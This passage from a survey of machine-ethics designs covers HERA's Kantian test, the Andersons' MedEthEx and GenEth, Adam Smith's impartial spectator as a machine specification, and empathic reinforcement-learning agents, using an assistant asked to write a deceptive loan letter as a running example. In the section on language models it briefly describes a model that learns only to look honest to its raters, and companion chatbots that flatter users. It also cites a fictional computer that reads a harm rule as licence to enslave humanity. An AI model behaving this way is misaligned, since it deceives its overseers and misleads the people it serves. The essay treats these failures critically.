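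Lindner and Bentzen added this test to HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agent), a free software library intended for machines such as companion robots. The programmer writes the model in a short file, and HERA reports whom the action treats as a means, whom it treats as an end, and whether the action is permissible. HERA already contained other moral principles, so a programmer can compare the results.

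Kantian and utilitarian machines sometimes judge the same act differently. Suppose Bob gives Alice flowers only because Celia will be happy to see Alice happy. Everyone gains, so a utilitarian machine would approve. The Kantian test forbids the gift because Alice's happiness is merely Bob's way of pleasing Celia, but permits it if he also aims to make Alice happy. Lindner and Bentzen admit that this is demanding. For example, a taxi passenger would need to have the driver's earnings among her goals. This seems stricter than Kant's formula, since most people would think it enough that the driver had agreed to the trip.

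The two readings lead to different results for Karli's assistant. Suppose the assistant's only goal is to finish the letter, and the model includes the fact that losing the money is bad for Jan. Jan's loss does not help finish the letter, so on Reading 1 the assistant does not use Jan and may write the letter. On Reading 2 the assistant must refuse, because it causes something that affects Jan, who gains nothing from the goal. Reading 1 is closer to the ordinary meaning of using someone, but it would excuse any assistant whose only goal was to complete its tasks.

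Reading 2 has its own drawback. In the trolley problem, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Bentzen and Lindner (2017) reported that Reading 1 permits diverting the tram and Reading 2 forbids it, while both permit doing nothing. They leave the choice of reading to the person building the model, who must therefore make a substantial moral decision before the program runs.

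Both readings also permit Bob to let Alice drown, because he is not using her for anything. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add a "meritorious principle", which selects, from the permissible actions, one whose goals benefit the most people. This principle requires Bob to rescue her. It is stricter than Kant's duty to help, because it applies to every choice. The program still cannot handle Kant's example of a man who neglects his talents. Laziness and hard work would both benefit the man, and the model cannot represent why Kant preferred the work.

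### Who is affected, and who has agreed

Olson objects that this design rests on an "informal and subjective notion of affect". It is fair to call the notion informal, because the definitions don't determine what counts as affecting someone, or as affecting them for the better. The programmer has to fill in the list by hand.

This matters most in their example of suicide. Bob is in great pain and his goal is to die. The model records that the suicide affects him but lists no effect of being dead, because he will no longer exist to benefit from it. He therefore treats himself as a means and not as an end, and the program forbids the suicide. But someone who believed that death can be good for a person in unbearable pain could add one entry to the list, and the program would permit the suicide. Philosophers disagree about whether that entry belongs there, and the logic does not help settle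 the question.

Calling Lindner and Bentzen's design "subjective" is less fair, at least in the case of the false promise, since it is hardly a matter of taste that losing 100 dollars is bad for Alice. Olson's own logic also requires human judgement at the input, but Lindner and Bentzen's design requires more, because the programmer must specify what is good and bad for people as well as what they are doing.

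A more serious problem is that the model of the false promise does not contain a promise. It leaves out what Bob said and what Alice believed, and it would look the same if he had picked her pocket. This omission can produce the wrong verdict. Karli's goal is to travel, and failing to repay Jan is only a side effect. Suppose she also plans to spend a little of the money on a present for Jan. One of her goals is now good for Jan and neither is bad for Jan, so she treats Jan as an end and the program permits the false promise. Jan's much larger loss doesn't count because the definition of an end is based only on goals.

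For a similar reason, a robot that tricked a patient into taking medicine for his own good would pass. The model would have to represent consent to catch such cases, and consent was central to the objection to the false promise.

### Ross's duties and MedEthEx

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, treat respect for a patient's own decisions as one duty among several. They began with a utilitarian program called JEREMY, after Jeremy Bentham, which multiplied each person's expected pleasure or displeasure by its likelihood and added up the results. They abandoned this approach because it could justify killing one person to save five. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006), Anderson, Anderson and Armen also rejected Kant's categorical imperative, arguing that no theory with a single absolute principle can adequately account for conflicting obligations.

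They turned instead to W. D. Ross, a British philosopher who held that people have several *prima facie* duties. A prima facie duty is binding unless a stronger duty overrides it. Ross listed seven:

- fidelity, or keeping promises and agreements
- reparation, or making amends for past wrongs
- gratitude, or returning favours
- justice, or treating people as they deserve
- beneficence, or doing good
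- nonmaleficence, or avoiding harm
- self-improvement

Ross gave no method for deciding which duty is stronger in a given case. He thought people should use their intuition, but Anderson and colleagues observed that this would allow someone to rationalise almost anything. Their solution was to collect cases on which ethicists agree and have a machine find a principle that fits those cases.

MedEthEx, their first system of this kind, advises on one medical dilemma, in which a competent adult patient refuses a treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy, from a standard biomedical ethics textbook that draws on Ross. Each action gets a score for each duty, from −2 for seriously violating it to +2 for satisfying it as fully as possible.

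In one training case, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs. In another, a man with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more fairly comfortable months, because he has convinced himself he does not have cancer. The ethicists said to accept the first refusal and challenge the second.

| Case and action | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
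|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic: accept (correct) | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Antibiotic: try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Chemotherapy: accept | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Chemotherapy: try again (correct) | +1 | +1 | −1 |

MedEthEx compares two actions by subtracting one set of scores from the other. In the antibiotic case, accepting is 4 points worse on nonmaleficence, 4 worse on beneficence and 3 better on autonomy. In the chemotherapy case, trying again is 2 better on each of the first two duties and 2 worse on autonomy.

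Adding up the duties with a fixed weight for each cannot produce both answers if the weights are sensible. Let *A* be the weight of autonomy and *S* the combined weight of the other two duties. The antibiotic case requires 3*A* to be greater than 4*S*, so autonomy must weigh over a third more than the other two combined. The chemotherapy case requires 2*S* to be greater than 2*A*, so autonomy must weigh less than they do.

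Anderson and colleagues therefore used inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules covering all the correct examples and none of the incorrect ones. MedEthEx learned four rules, and it ranks one action above another if the action satisfies any of them. One rule, which covers the antibiotic case, requires the action to be at least 3 points better on autonomy, however badly it does on the other duties. Another, which covers the chemotherapy case, requires it to be at least 1 point better on nonmaleficence and no more than 2 points worse on autonomy.

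Under these rules, the health worker should accept a fully autonomous refusal, but challenge one that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would cause any avoidable harm or a severe loss of benefit.

The system learned this principle from four of the 18 possible cases, and the principle also covered the other 14. Learning from so few cases is impressive, but the right answers came from one book on medical decisions and the project's own ethicist. Whoever assigns the scores also makes much of the moral judgement. They must decide whether a frightened or misinformed patient is choosing autonomously, and the rest is fairly easy after that.

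### GenEth and the Ethical Turing Test

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a system that extends the method to other kinds of dilemma. The system starts with no list of duties. An ethicist enters a case, says which action is better and identifies the morally relevant features, and the system infers a duty to increase or reduce each feature.

GenEth starts with a principle so general that every action counts as preferable to every other. It gradually raises the minimum scores until the principle excludes all the wrong answers, and adds a new rule whenever this would also exclude a right one. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth reports a contradiction. The ethicist must then find a feature that distinguishes the cases, use a wider range of scores or change one of the verdicts.

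One of GenEth's examples is a car that can take control from its driver. The ethicists said it should do so if the driver is speeding for no apparent reason, but not if the driver is rushing a passenger to hospital. GenEth learned to prevent speeding unless doing so would expose someone to more serious harm. The car should also take over from a driver who keeps drifting out of the lane on an empty road. It takes much less to override the driver's autonomy here than a patient's in MedEthEx.

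To test the principles, the Andersons devised an "Ethical Turing Test", which compares a machine's choices with those of ethicists. They put 28 questions to five ethicists, covering medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists' answers matched GenEth's in 123 of 140 cases (88%), including a majority of the answers to each question.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because about 60% of the questions came from cases GenEth had trained on, and one of the five ethicists worked on the project and gave the same answer as GenEth every time. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 of 112, or 85%. Agreement was lowest on refusals of treatment, the subject of MedEthEx. The test suggests that the principles were not peculiar to one ethicist, but it provides little evidence of how well they would work in a really unfamiliar case.

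The Andersons later extended the approach from giving advice to controlling a simulated robot and a real one, in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018). *METHAD*, another medical advice system, applies the same textbook's principles using a different technique, a network of causal links between facts about the patient and the decision.

### How Kantian the design is

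Anderson and colleagues describe Ross's first four duties as Kantian in spirit. The rule about fully autonomous refusals is also Kantian in character, because no benefit to the patient can outweigh it. The system can justify a decision by citing the rule it used and the cases it learned the rule from.

The design's foundations are not Kantian, because it takes duties from a list or from an ethicist and learns their relative strength from examples, whereas Kant hoped to derive duties from reason. It also does not test maxims. Anderson and Anderson characterise an action solely by how far it satisfies or violates each duty, so the agent's purpose matters only if someone makes it a feature. The design combines a top-down set of duties with a bottom-up method for learning how to rank them.

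Such a machine should have little difficulty with Karli's letter. Writing it would help Karli and respect her wishes, but it would also deceive and harm Jan, so ethicists would presumably agree that the assistant should refuse. However, a machine trained only on this case might learn a very crude rule against deception. It would need contrasting cases, such as a misleading letter that lures Jan to a surprise party.

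### When duties clash

Weighing several duties has an advantage over a single test when Karli is honest but her duties conflict. Suppose she has promised to repay Jan on Friday, but that day her brother needs the money for urgent medicine. Kant's distinction between strict and loose duties favours keeping the promise, which seems harsh if Jan could easily wait a week. If Karli has made two promises and can keep only one, both duties are strict and the distinction does not help. Ross would ask which duty is stronger in the circumstances, and a machine like GenEth could learn an answer if ethicists agreed about enough similar cases.

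Hooker and Kim think this gives intuition too much authority in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018). They cite evidence that irrelevant details sway people's moral intuitions, and argue that professional ethicists are no more reliable. Their support for the claim about ethicists is weak, because the review they cite is mainly about whether ethicists behave as they say people should.

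One proposed design applies several tests in a fixed order. An action must first pass a version of the universalisation test. It must also not interfere with other people's plans without their informed consent. The machine then chooses whichever remaining action does the most good, so benefit never competes with autonomy.

They illustrate the difference with a patient who refuses a medicine that would make him slightly more comfortable. The Andersons say a reminder system should not notify the overseer, out of respect for the patient's autonomy. Hooker and Kim reply that the patient may dislike the notification, but it does not violate his autonomy because it does not stop him from doing anything he plans to do. This view of autonomy seems too narrow. Telling a patient's employer about his illness might not interfere with his plans either, but most people would think the patient should decide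 whether the employer is told.

Hooker and Kim also imagine a company that raises its share price by giving false evidence that sends a manager to prison. If 10,000 shareholders each gain one point of benefit, they argue, the Andersons' system must score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001, although −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. This would be a good objection to a machine that added up scores, but MedEthEx already has a rule under which a large enough difference in autonomy overrides the other duties, and a similar rule could protect the manager. Her protection would depend on ethicists' judgement, because they would supply the cases from which the machine learned the rule.

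The Andersons hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. They repeated this in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), recommending that humans stay involved when people do not agree on the ethics. GenEth can at least show whether the ethicists disagree about which features matter, how strongly they are present or how much weight they deserve. Hooker and Kim object that a machine may have to act anyway, and that not choosing is itself a choice. Their objection matters more for a machine that has no time to consult anyone, such as a car about to hit a pedestrian, than for an assistant that can put off writing a letter.

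## Adam Smith's theory as a design for a machine

HERA and GenEth both depend on a person to judge how an action affects others. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759, last revised in 1790), Adam Smith tried to explain how people make such judgements. He argued that they begin by imagining themselves in someone else's position.

### From sympathy to general rules

Smith wrote that we cannot feel another person's pain directly, even if that person is our brother on the rack. We can only imagine what we would feel in his place, which gives us a weaker version of his feeling. Smith called this sympathy, and he used the word for sharing any feeling, including joy, gratitude and resentment.

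Smith's friend David Hume thought of sympathy roughly as contagion, with one person catching a feeling from another. *Feeling, cognition, and the eighteenth-century context of Kantian sympathy* (Hildebrand, 2023) contrasts this with Smith's view that sympathy takes an act of imagination. Smith admitted that grief and joy sometimes seem to spread from face to face. But the sight of a furious man does not make us angry with his enemies, and until we know what provoked him, we are more likely to take their side. Smith concluded that sympathy comes more from the situation than from the emotion someone shows. This is why we can feel things for people that they do not feel themselves, as when we pity a man who has lost his reason even though he laughs and sings.

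Next, we compare what we would feel in the situation with what the other person shows. If the two roughly agree, we judge the person's feeling proper, meaning that it suits its cause. If a man sobs over a broken teacup, we cannot share his grief, so we think it excessive. Onlookers always feel less than the sufferer does, so an exact match is impossible, and sufferers learn to lower their feelings to a level that others can share.

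Propriety concerns the cause of a feeling, while merit and demerit concern the effects it aims at or tends to produce. In a passage quoted in a Liberty Fund essay, Smith wrote that an action deserves punishment only if it tends to hurt someone and comes from an improper motive. A spectator shares the victim's resentment only when both conditions are met.

This method needs a correction when our own interests are at stake, because they look enormous to us. Smith compared the problem to the view from his study, where a landscape of woods and mountains seemed no bigger than the little window. To judge the real proportions, he had to imagine himself somewhere else. His moral example is a humane European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed China. The man says some sad and thoughtful things and then sleeps soundly, though he would lie awake if he expected to lose his little finger the next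 day. Yet he would never sacrifice a hundred million strangers to save the finger. Smith explains that the man can view the matter through the eyes of an impartial spectator, a third person with no particular connection to either side. When we examine our own conduct, we divide ourselves in two, and one half judges the other from the spectator's position.

In Smith's theory, people form general rules last, after judging particular cases. Smith argued that someone who saw the first murder would have detested it at once, without consulting a rule against killing. People notice which actions they and those around them detest, and generalise from these cases. The rules are still useful, because we are worst at judging our own conduct just before we act, when passion is strongest. A furious man might think his enemy's death a small compensation for a wrong, but he has seen how horrible other people's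 revenge looks and has made it a rule to abstain from it. Smith thought several eminent philosophers were wrong to suppose that people judge as a court does, by finding the rule first and then checking whether the case falls under it. A top-down machine also starts with the rule.

### A specification, and its verdict on Karli

Smith was describing people, but his account divides fairly easily into parts that a programmer could try to build:

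1. **A model of the situation.** It records what each person did, knows, wants and stands to lose.
2. **A model of feelings.** It estimates what each person would feel in that situation, now and later, and what motive lies behind the action.
3. **A correction for partiality.** It estimates the feelings of someone who knows the facts and has no connection with either side. One simple check is to swap the parties round and see whether the verdict changes.
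4. **A verdict.** The machine approves of a motive if the spectator could share it. It condemns an action if the spectator could not share the agent's motive and would share the victim's resentment.

The machine could also store rules that summarise its past verdicts, to use when time is short or there is reason to distrust its information.

In Karli's case, the situation model would contain her wish to travel, her intention not to repay, and Jan's belief that she will repay. Smith's sympathy depends on the situation, so the feelings model should estimate what Jan would feel on learning what Karli intends, presumably hurt and resentment. Smith mentions deceivers among the people whose victims' resentment we readily share. A machine that instead judged the letter by Jan's mood on reading it would find nothing wrong, because Jan feels fine and may even be pleased to help a friend.

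The correction for partiality matters because the assistant has heard only from Karli, so her longing to travel looks closer and larger than Jan's loss. A spectator with no connection to either could probably share the longing, but not her willingness to cheat a friend to satisfy it. Her motive is improper, the action tends to hurt Jan, and the spectator shares Jan's resentment, so the machine condemns the false promise.

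It would do so even if Jan were rich and Karli desperately poor. Smith wrote that a poor man must neither defraud nor steal from a rich one, even if he would gain far more than the rich man would lose. A Smithian machine therefore does more than add up everyone's feelings.

Smith also took promises very seriously. In his lectures, he traced the force of a contract to the reasonable expectation that a promise raises in the other person (quoted in Open Casebook's *Contract as a Principle of Order*). Karli means to exploit that expectation. Smith thought it somewhat dishonourable to break even a promise made to a villain to save one's life, but he allowed that more sacred duties, such as those of natural affection, could override such a promise. If Karli had honestly promised to repay Jan on Friday and then needed the money for her brother's medicine, Smith would probably let her delay, but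 he would expect her to feel bad about it.

Smith's theory gives the same verdict on the false promise as Kant's, but the verdict depends on Karli's motive and Jan's resentment rather than on what would happen if everyone lied. Honest borrowing is acceptable, even if Karli later loses her job and cannot repay, because the spectator can share her motive. A misleading letter that lures Jan to a surprise party is also acceptable. Revenge was a hard case for the universalisation test, but Smith's theory handles it directly because the spectator shares a victim's resentment only up to a point.

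The assistant's part is harder to judge, because Smith held that the virtue or vice of an action ultimately depends on the feeling it comes from, and the assistant may have no feelings. One solution is to judge the letter as if a human secretary were writing it. A spectator could hardly share a secretary's eagerness to please if it extended to helping an employer cheat a friend.

The biggest gap in the specification is in the last step, where Smith does not say how to calculate which feelings a spectator could share or how strong they may be. Someone has to supply that standard, either from their own judgement or from data about how people react.

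### Tomczak's external spectator

Tomczak (2023), in *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, proposed using an AI to supplement the spectator that people already carry in their heads. He hoped it would help with three criticisms of Smith:

- The spectator picks up the biases of the society around it.
- There is no clear procedure for consulting it.
- Nobody can tell in advance whether its advice is justified.

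On bias, Tomczak suggests that a machine could learn from a much wider range of social circumstances than any one person experiences. He recognises that an AI with no knowledge from outside our society might amplify our faults by repeating them back to us. On procedure, he says we know how to query an AI, though we would also need to be able to interpret and challenge its answers. This reply is thin, because knowing how to query a machine doesn't tell us how it should weigh Karli's wishes against Jan's loss.

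He largely concedes the third criticism. Even if an AI could explain its answer, we might have no way to tell whether that answer or our own conscience was better justified. He therefore recommends treating the AI as a second opinion and leaving responsibility with the person.

Tomczak also sketches a decision-making AI that consults several internal moral agents, each dedicated to one ethical problem. He compares them to a list of Kantian maxims, an idea he takes from Powers. The main AI would have to recognise which agents suited a situation, so this design shares the Kantian difficulty of deciding how to describe an action.

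He admits that existing machines fall short of Smith's spectator. A spectator must understand emotions, "without which there cannot be true sympathy", and researchers disagree about how many emotions people express without words. This problem seems less damaging than he supposes, because it mainly affects machines that read faces, whereas Smith's sympathy starts from the situation.

Smith even describes approving of a feeling without sharing it. We may be too busy to feel anything when we hear that a passing stranger has just lost his father, but we approve of his grief because we know from experience that we would share it if we stopped to think. A machine could make that sort of prediction. Hildebrand argues that Kant, who knew and admired Smith's book, adapted Smith's idea into a skill of understanding others, for which feeling is useful but not necessary.

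Smith thought we use our own sensations to imagine another person's pain. A machine without sensations must rely on what people report instead, so it will probably do worst with those who cannot report much, such as infants.

### Arvan's trilemma

In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, Arvan reached a somewhat similar design by elimination. He argued that the three usual ways of getting a machine to interpret moral principles all fail.

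The programmers can fix the meaning of each principle in advance. But a machine that took Kant's ban on lying to mean "never utter a statement you believe to be false" could not help with Jan's surprise party. Arvan's example is the robot in the film *I, Robot* that rescues a detective instead of a child because the child's chance of survival is slightly lower. The programmers can instead give the machine some freedom to interpret the principles, but people disagree about what moral principles mean, and the machine may find loopholes. In the same film, the central computer interprets a rule against letting humans come to harm as a reason to enslave humanity. Finally, the machine can learn from human behaviour, but then it will probably learn our failings too, and magnify them if it is more capable than we are.

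A film can show that a failure is imaginable, but not that it is likely. However, the first two problems resemble difficulties in real designs, such as HERA's rival definitions of "means" and the maxims that people tailor to pass the universalisation test.

In Arvan's view, people solve the problem by "mental time-travel", simulating different possible pasts and futures. This leads them through a six-step process of negotiating, and later renegotiating, what their principles require. He expects machines with more processing power to do this more reliably and to make better choices than people do, by people's own standards. For Karli's letter, a machine might simulate the months in which Jan waits for the money, begins to suspect and finally learns the truth. The machine could then predict how Jan would come to regard the letter, even without a perfect definition of "deceive".

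Smith was troubled that we see our own conduct coolly only after passion has faded, when it is usually too late. Simulating the future would also help with this problem by giving us something like that later view before we act.

But a good swindler is also very good at imagining how the victim will react. The better the assistant can predict Jan's reactions, the more persuasive it can make the false promise. Arvan's account of how people manage includes both their motives and their ability to simulate, but extra processing power improves only the ability. The machine would still need a reason to care how things turn out for Jan.

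### Harms without rules, and Prinz's objection

The main attraction of an empathy-based design is that it can detect harms nobody has written a rule about. Suppose Karli intends to repay Jan, but asks the assistant to mention in the letter that Jan's late mother always said friends should help each other. Everything in the letter is true, so it would not break a rule against deception, but someone who imagined Jan reading it would notice the cruelty at once.

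Empathy can also reveal harms that a list omits, such as the betrayal that HERA's model of the false promise left out. In Smith's murder story, the dying victim complains more about his friend's treachery than about the violence. If Smith is right that moral rules summarise earlier reactions to particular cases, a machine that has only the rules can recognise only the kinds of harm people have already noticed.

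The philosopher Jesse Prinz argues in *Against Empathy* (2011) that empathy is a poor guide to morality because it favours people who are near or similar to us. He cites an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues, in which encouraging people to empathise with one patient made them much more likely to move her up a waiting list ahead of others in greater need. Prinz also thinks moral judgement does not require empathy, since people condemn tax evasion, for example, without picturing anyone's suffering.

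Smith could accept much of this. He makes a similar complaint about our feelings in his earthquake example, and he says that "the soft power of humanity" is too weak to restrain self-love. The impartial spectator is meant to correct this problem. Batson's experiment therefore counts against a machine that models feelings but has no correction for partiality. After sympathising with one patient, a Smithian machine would have to view her and the other patients from the same distance.

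This reply works better against some biases than others. Taking a third person's position removes one's own stake but provides no knowledge of unfamiliar lives. If we understand people by imagining ourselves in their place, we will probably understand people like us better, however fair we try to be. A machine that learned mostly from one country's writing would have the same problem.

Smith rejected complete impartiality. He thought a man who felt no more for the death of his own son than for the death of anyone else's would not be a good father, and that there was no point in worrying about distant people whom we can neither help nor harm. A machine designed to give everyone equal weight would therefore depart from Smith's theory.

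### Whether the spectator repeats its society's prejudices

Smith thought we learn to judge ourselves by seeing how others react to us, as if in a mirror. Some of the reactions he describes are not admirable. He observed that people feel little compassion for mere poverty but sincerely pity someone who falls from riches. A machine that copied these spectators would give more weight to the ruin of a wealthy Jan than to the hardship of a Jan who had always been poor.

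Smith's best defence is his distinction between praise and praiseworthiness. People want to deserve approval as well as receive it, so they care what fully informed observers would think of them. This should correct prejudices that come from false beliefs, but it does less to correct contempt that persists when people know the facts, such as contempt for a beggar whose poverty is obvious.

Smith was especially pessimistic about political and religious factions, whose members attribute their own prejudices even to God. Tomczak's remedy is to include the views of people far outside one's own society. That should help, but the prejudices of several societies may not cancel out.

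*Justice After Identity* (2026) places Smith's spectator in a long tradition of impartial standpoints that led to John Rawls, who imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. A complaint about theories like Rawls's is that they start with idealised free and equal citizens, so they may not help us diagnose what is wrong with institutions that grew up under oppression. Smith starts with how real people react, which makes his theory less abstract but also makes it easier for injustice in those reactions to become part of the spectator's standard.

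### Language models as spectators

*What if AI didn't want to destroy us* (2026), an essay in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, argues that language models already work much like Smith's spectator. Both learn from many particular cases instead of explicit rules, and both learn what other people approve of. Language models learn this partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward the kinds of answers people prefer.

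The essay concedes that a system that learns from recorded approval learns to be praised rather than to be praiseworthy. It replies that Smith's spectator also begins with the desire for praise and gradually becomes independent of it. On this view, AI companies have taken a step in the right direction by training models to evaluate themselves against stated principles.

Smith, however, denied that the love of praiseworthiness comes entirely from the love of praise, and held that nature had given people a separate desire to deserve approval. The desire for approval alone, he wrote, could only have led to "the affectation of virtue, and to the concealment of vice". That would also describe a model that had learned to look honest to the people rating it. Training the model to check itself against principles might help, as Smith's general rules help a person whose judgement is biased, but it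 is unclear whether this would give it a desire to deserve approval. Il Foglio's essay also acknowledges that machines have "the judge without the court", because they have felt neither pleasure nor pain and face no consequences for their mistakes.

A flattering assistant may be worse than no spectator. Smith warned that our moral feelings are most easily corrupted when an indulgent, partial spectator is close by and the impartial one is far away. He advised people in trouble to seek out strangers rather than rely on sympathetic friends.

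AdamSmithWorks' *Artificial Sociality* (2025) makes the related point that robot companions tend to tell users what they want to hear, whereas in Smith's theory both people have to adjust their feelings to reach agreement. The essay draws on only brief use of one chatbot, Replika, and leaves open whether robots could do better. But an assistant that only shared Karli's frustration at being unable to afford her trip would give her no reason to consider how Jan would see the letter.

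Even a perfectly impartial machine might weaken people's own moral judgement. Cosmos Institute's *The Artificial Spectator* argues that the impartial spectator must be internal, because people develop judgement by doing the imagining themselves. Relying on an AI would be like trying to get stronger by sending someone else to the gym, and might produce people who "can receive moral judgments but can no longer generate them". When a child asks why he cannot take a toy from a friend who has two, a parent should struggle through an explanation, even if an AI could give a perfect one.

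The essay's evidence is mainly Smith's and Aristotle's views and a few anecdotes, such as drivers who follow bad directions from Google Maps, so it is hard to tell how much judgement people would lose. Smith also thought that real spectators sometimes have to awaken the imagined one inside us. An AI might do this by describing how Jan would feel on learning the truth and leaving Karli to draw the conclusion. But the objection applies mainly to machines that give moral advice. Karli's assistant still has to decide whether to write the letter, however much she judges for herself.

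## Learning agents that model how others fare

A Smithian machine needs to estimate how its actions affect other people. Several teams have tried to build agents that learn to do this, usually through reinforcement learning. The agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. It learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Many such agents estimate a value *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward they can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*, with later rewards counting for less. A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that learns these estimates. Nothing outside the reward affects what the agent learns, so a cleaning robot rewarded only for clean floors has no incentive to avoid hitting the cat.

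Psychologists distinguish two kinds of empathy. Affective (or emotional) empathy is sharing another's feeling, as when someone winces at a stranger's injury. Cognitive empathy is inferring what another person thinks or feels, which one can do without sharing it. What Adam Smith called sympathy involves both. A swindler can have cognitive empathy without being kind, and *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (Millidge, 2023) makes the same point about machines. Recognising a feeling doesn't guarantee a fitting response either. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports that a small language model's internal activity revealed the emotion in a message with 63.6% accuracy, but that the model's replies only partly reflected that emotion.

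### Swapping places with a cat

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, described an agent called Empathic DQN, loosely based on the golden rule. It learns two sets of values. The first, *Q*, covers only its own rewards. The second also takes account of another agent, and determines what Empathic DQN does. After each action, it goes through these steps:

1. It observes its reward *r* and the new state *s*′, and updates *Q* as an ordinary DQN would.
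2. It constructs an imaginary state *z*, in which it and the other agent have swapped places.
3. It uses *Q* to estimate how well it would do in *z*, and treats this as an estimate of how well the other agent is doing.
4. It adjusts its second set of values towards a weighted average of the two estimates:

*y* = β[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)] + (1 − β)γ max *Q*(*z*, *a*′)

Here "max" means the value of the best available action, and γ discounts later rewards. The weight β sets how selfish the agent is. At β = 1 the agent is an ordinary DQN, and at β = 0 it pursues only what it estimates to be the other's interest.

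Bussmann and colleagues tested the agent on two simple simulated boards called grid worlds. In the first, a robot shares a room with a cat that wanders at random. The robot gets one point for every step it survives, up to 500 steps. If the two collide, whichever was above or to the right harms the other. The episode ends if the robot is harmed, while a harmed cat disappears.

The robot gets no reward or penalty for what happens to the cat, but it learns from its own collisions that being just below or to the left of the cat is dangerous. When it evaluates a state with their positions swapped, it therefore gives the state a low value if the cat is just below or to the left of the robot.

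Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often. They learned more slowly and survived for less time on average, because getting rid of the cat removes the only danger in the room. Still, they eventually learned to survive without harming it. An ordinary DQN with a 100-point penalty for harming the cat also did less harm, but only because its programmers had anticipated the problem.

In the second world, a robot and a randomly moving human collect nine batteries. Each earns 1 point for their first battery and 0.1 less for each one after that. A robot that took all nine would score 5.4, while a five-four split would give scores of 4.0 and 3.4, for a total of 7.4. The researchers measured equality as twice the smaller score divided by the combined score, which is 0 if the robot takes everything and 0.92 for the five-four split. Equality was highest at β = 0.5. The robot hoarded batteries at β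 = 1 and took fewer than the human at β = 0.25.

These are proofs of concept that had a good deal of help from the programmers, who told the agent which object was the other agent and wrote the procedure for swapping places. The robot could even construct the cat's view when the cat was out of sight.

### The weight on self

Suppose an action would gain the agent 10 and cost someone else 30, while doing nothing would affect neither. Without the discount, the action is worth 10β − 30(1 − β), or 40β − 30, which is positive only if β is above 0.75.

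| β | Own gain, weighted | Other's loss, weighted | Total | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +5 | −15 | −10 | Refrain |
| 0.75 | +7.5 | −7.5 | 0 | Indifferent |
| 0.8 | +8 | −6 | +2 | Act |
| 0.9 | +9 | −3 | +6 | Act |

In general, the choice reverses where β equals the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. Programmers set β by hand, and the method provides no way to determine which value is right.

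Swapping the parties shows how partial a given weight is. An agent with β = 0.8 would take 10 even if someone else lost 30 as a result, but it would refuse to lose 30 so that someone else could gain 10. At β = 0.5 it would refuse both. Equal weights therefore remove one kind of partiality and are the closest this design comes to an impartial spectator.

They are not very close, though. An assistant that treats Karli's gain of 10 as its own and gives Jan's loss equal weight will not write the letter if Jan stands to lose 30. It would write it only if it gave his loss less than a third of the weight of Karli's gain. But if Jan is so rich that the loss is only 5, the assistant will write the letter even with equal weights. Smith's theory condemns the fraud in both cases.

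The formula also ignores how the loss comes about. Suppose Karli gains 10 by honestly winning a job that Jan wanted, and Jan loses 30. The numbers are the same as for the fraud, so the agent must treat the two cases alike. Smith wrote that in the race for wealth a man may run as hard as he can, but that spectators turn against him if he jostles a rival or throws him down. An agent that only sums weighted gains and losses cannot make this distinction, whatever the weights.

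### Projecting one's own tastes

Another problem with Empathic DQN is that it estimates how others fare by using its own values, which they may not share. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a robot that gets a reward for plugging itself into the wall, which a cat would not enjoy. The agent can also misjudge how strongly an outcome affects others. If Jan would lose 30 but the agent uses its own values and estimates the loss at 10, the choice flips at 0.5 instead of 0.75.

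One remedy they suggest is the "silver rule", which tells people not to do to others what they would not want done to themselves. An agent could approximate this by projecting only its negative rewards onto others, since physical damage is bad for nearly everyone. A more ambitious remedy is the "platinum rule", which tells people to treat others as those others want to be treated, and so requires finding out what they want.

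Smith's sympathy is closer to the platinum rule than Empathic DQN is, because Empathic DQN evaluates the other's situation using its own values. Smith insisted that we imagine having the other person's character as well as being in their situation. He pointed out that a man can sympathise with a woman in childbirth although he cannot imagine suffering her pains as himself.

Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, in *EMOTE* (2024), also tried to change the agent's character. They started from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that might explain an agent's behaviour. Usually, many different rewards could explain the same behaviour. Someone who walks from A to B may like B or dislike A. EMOTE narrows the possibilities by assuming that for everything one agent values, the other values some counterpart about as much. Someone who loves chocolate and hates liquorice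 can then understand a liquorice lover by imagining that the liquorice is chocolate.

EMOTE does this with an "Imagination Network", which redraws the other agent's situation in terms of the learner's own values. If the other agent is heading for a green pellet, the network might turn it into the colour the learner collects. A copy of the learner's own *Q* then scores the redrawn scene. Training minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

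(1 − δ) × (error in predicting the other's action) + δ × (difference between the original and redrawn scenes)

The first term makes the redrawn scene account for what the other agent did, and the second keeps the changes small. EMOTE then infers the other agent's reward from the resulting values as *Q*(*s*, *a*) − γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), the value of the current action minus the discounted value of the best next action.

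In one game, a learner and two other agents each collected pellets of their own colour. A selfish learner took an average of 2.38 pellets from one of the other agents and 1.66 from the second, and it won 95% of the time. The better version of EMOTE took 1.75 and 1.08 and won almost as often, at 93%. However, an older inverse reinforcement learning method took 1.90 and 1.26 and won 94% of the time, and the margins of error overlap.

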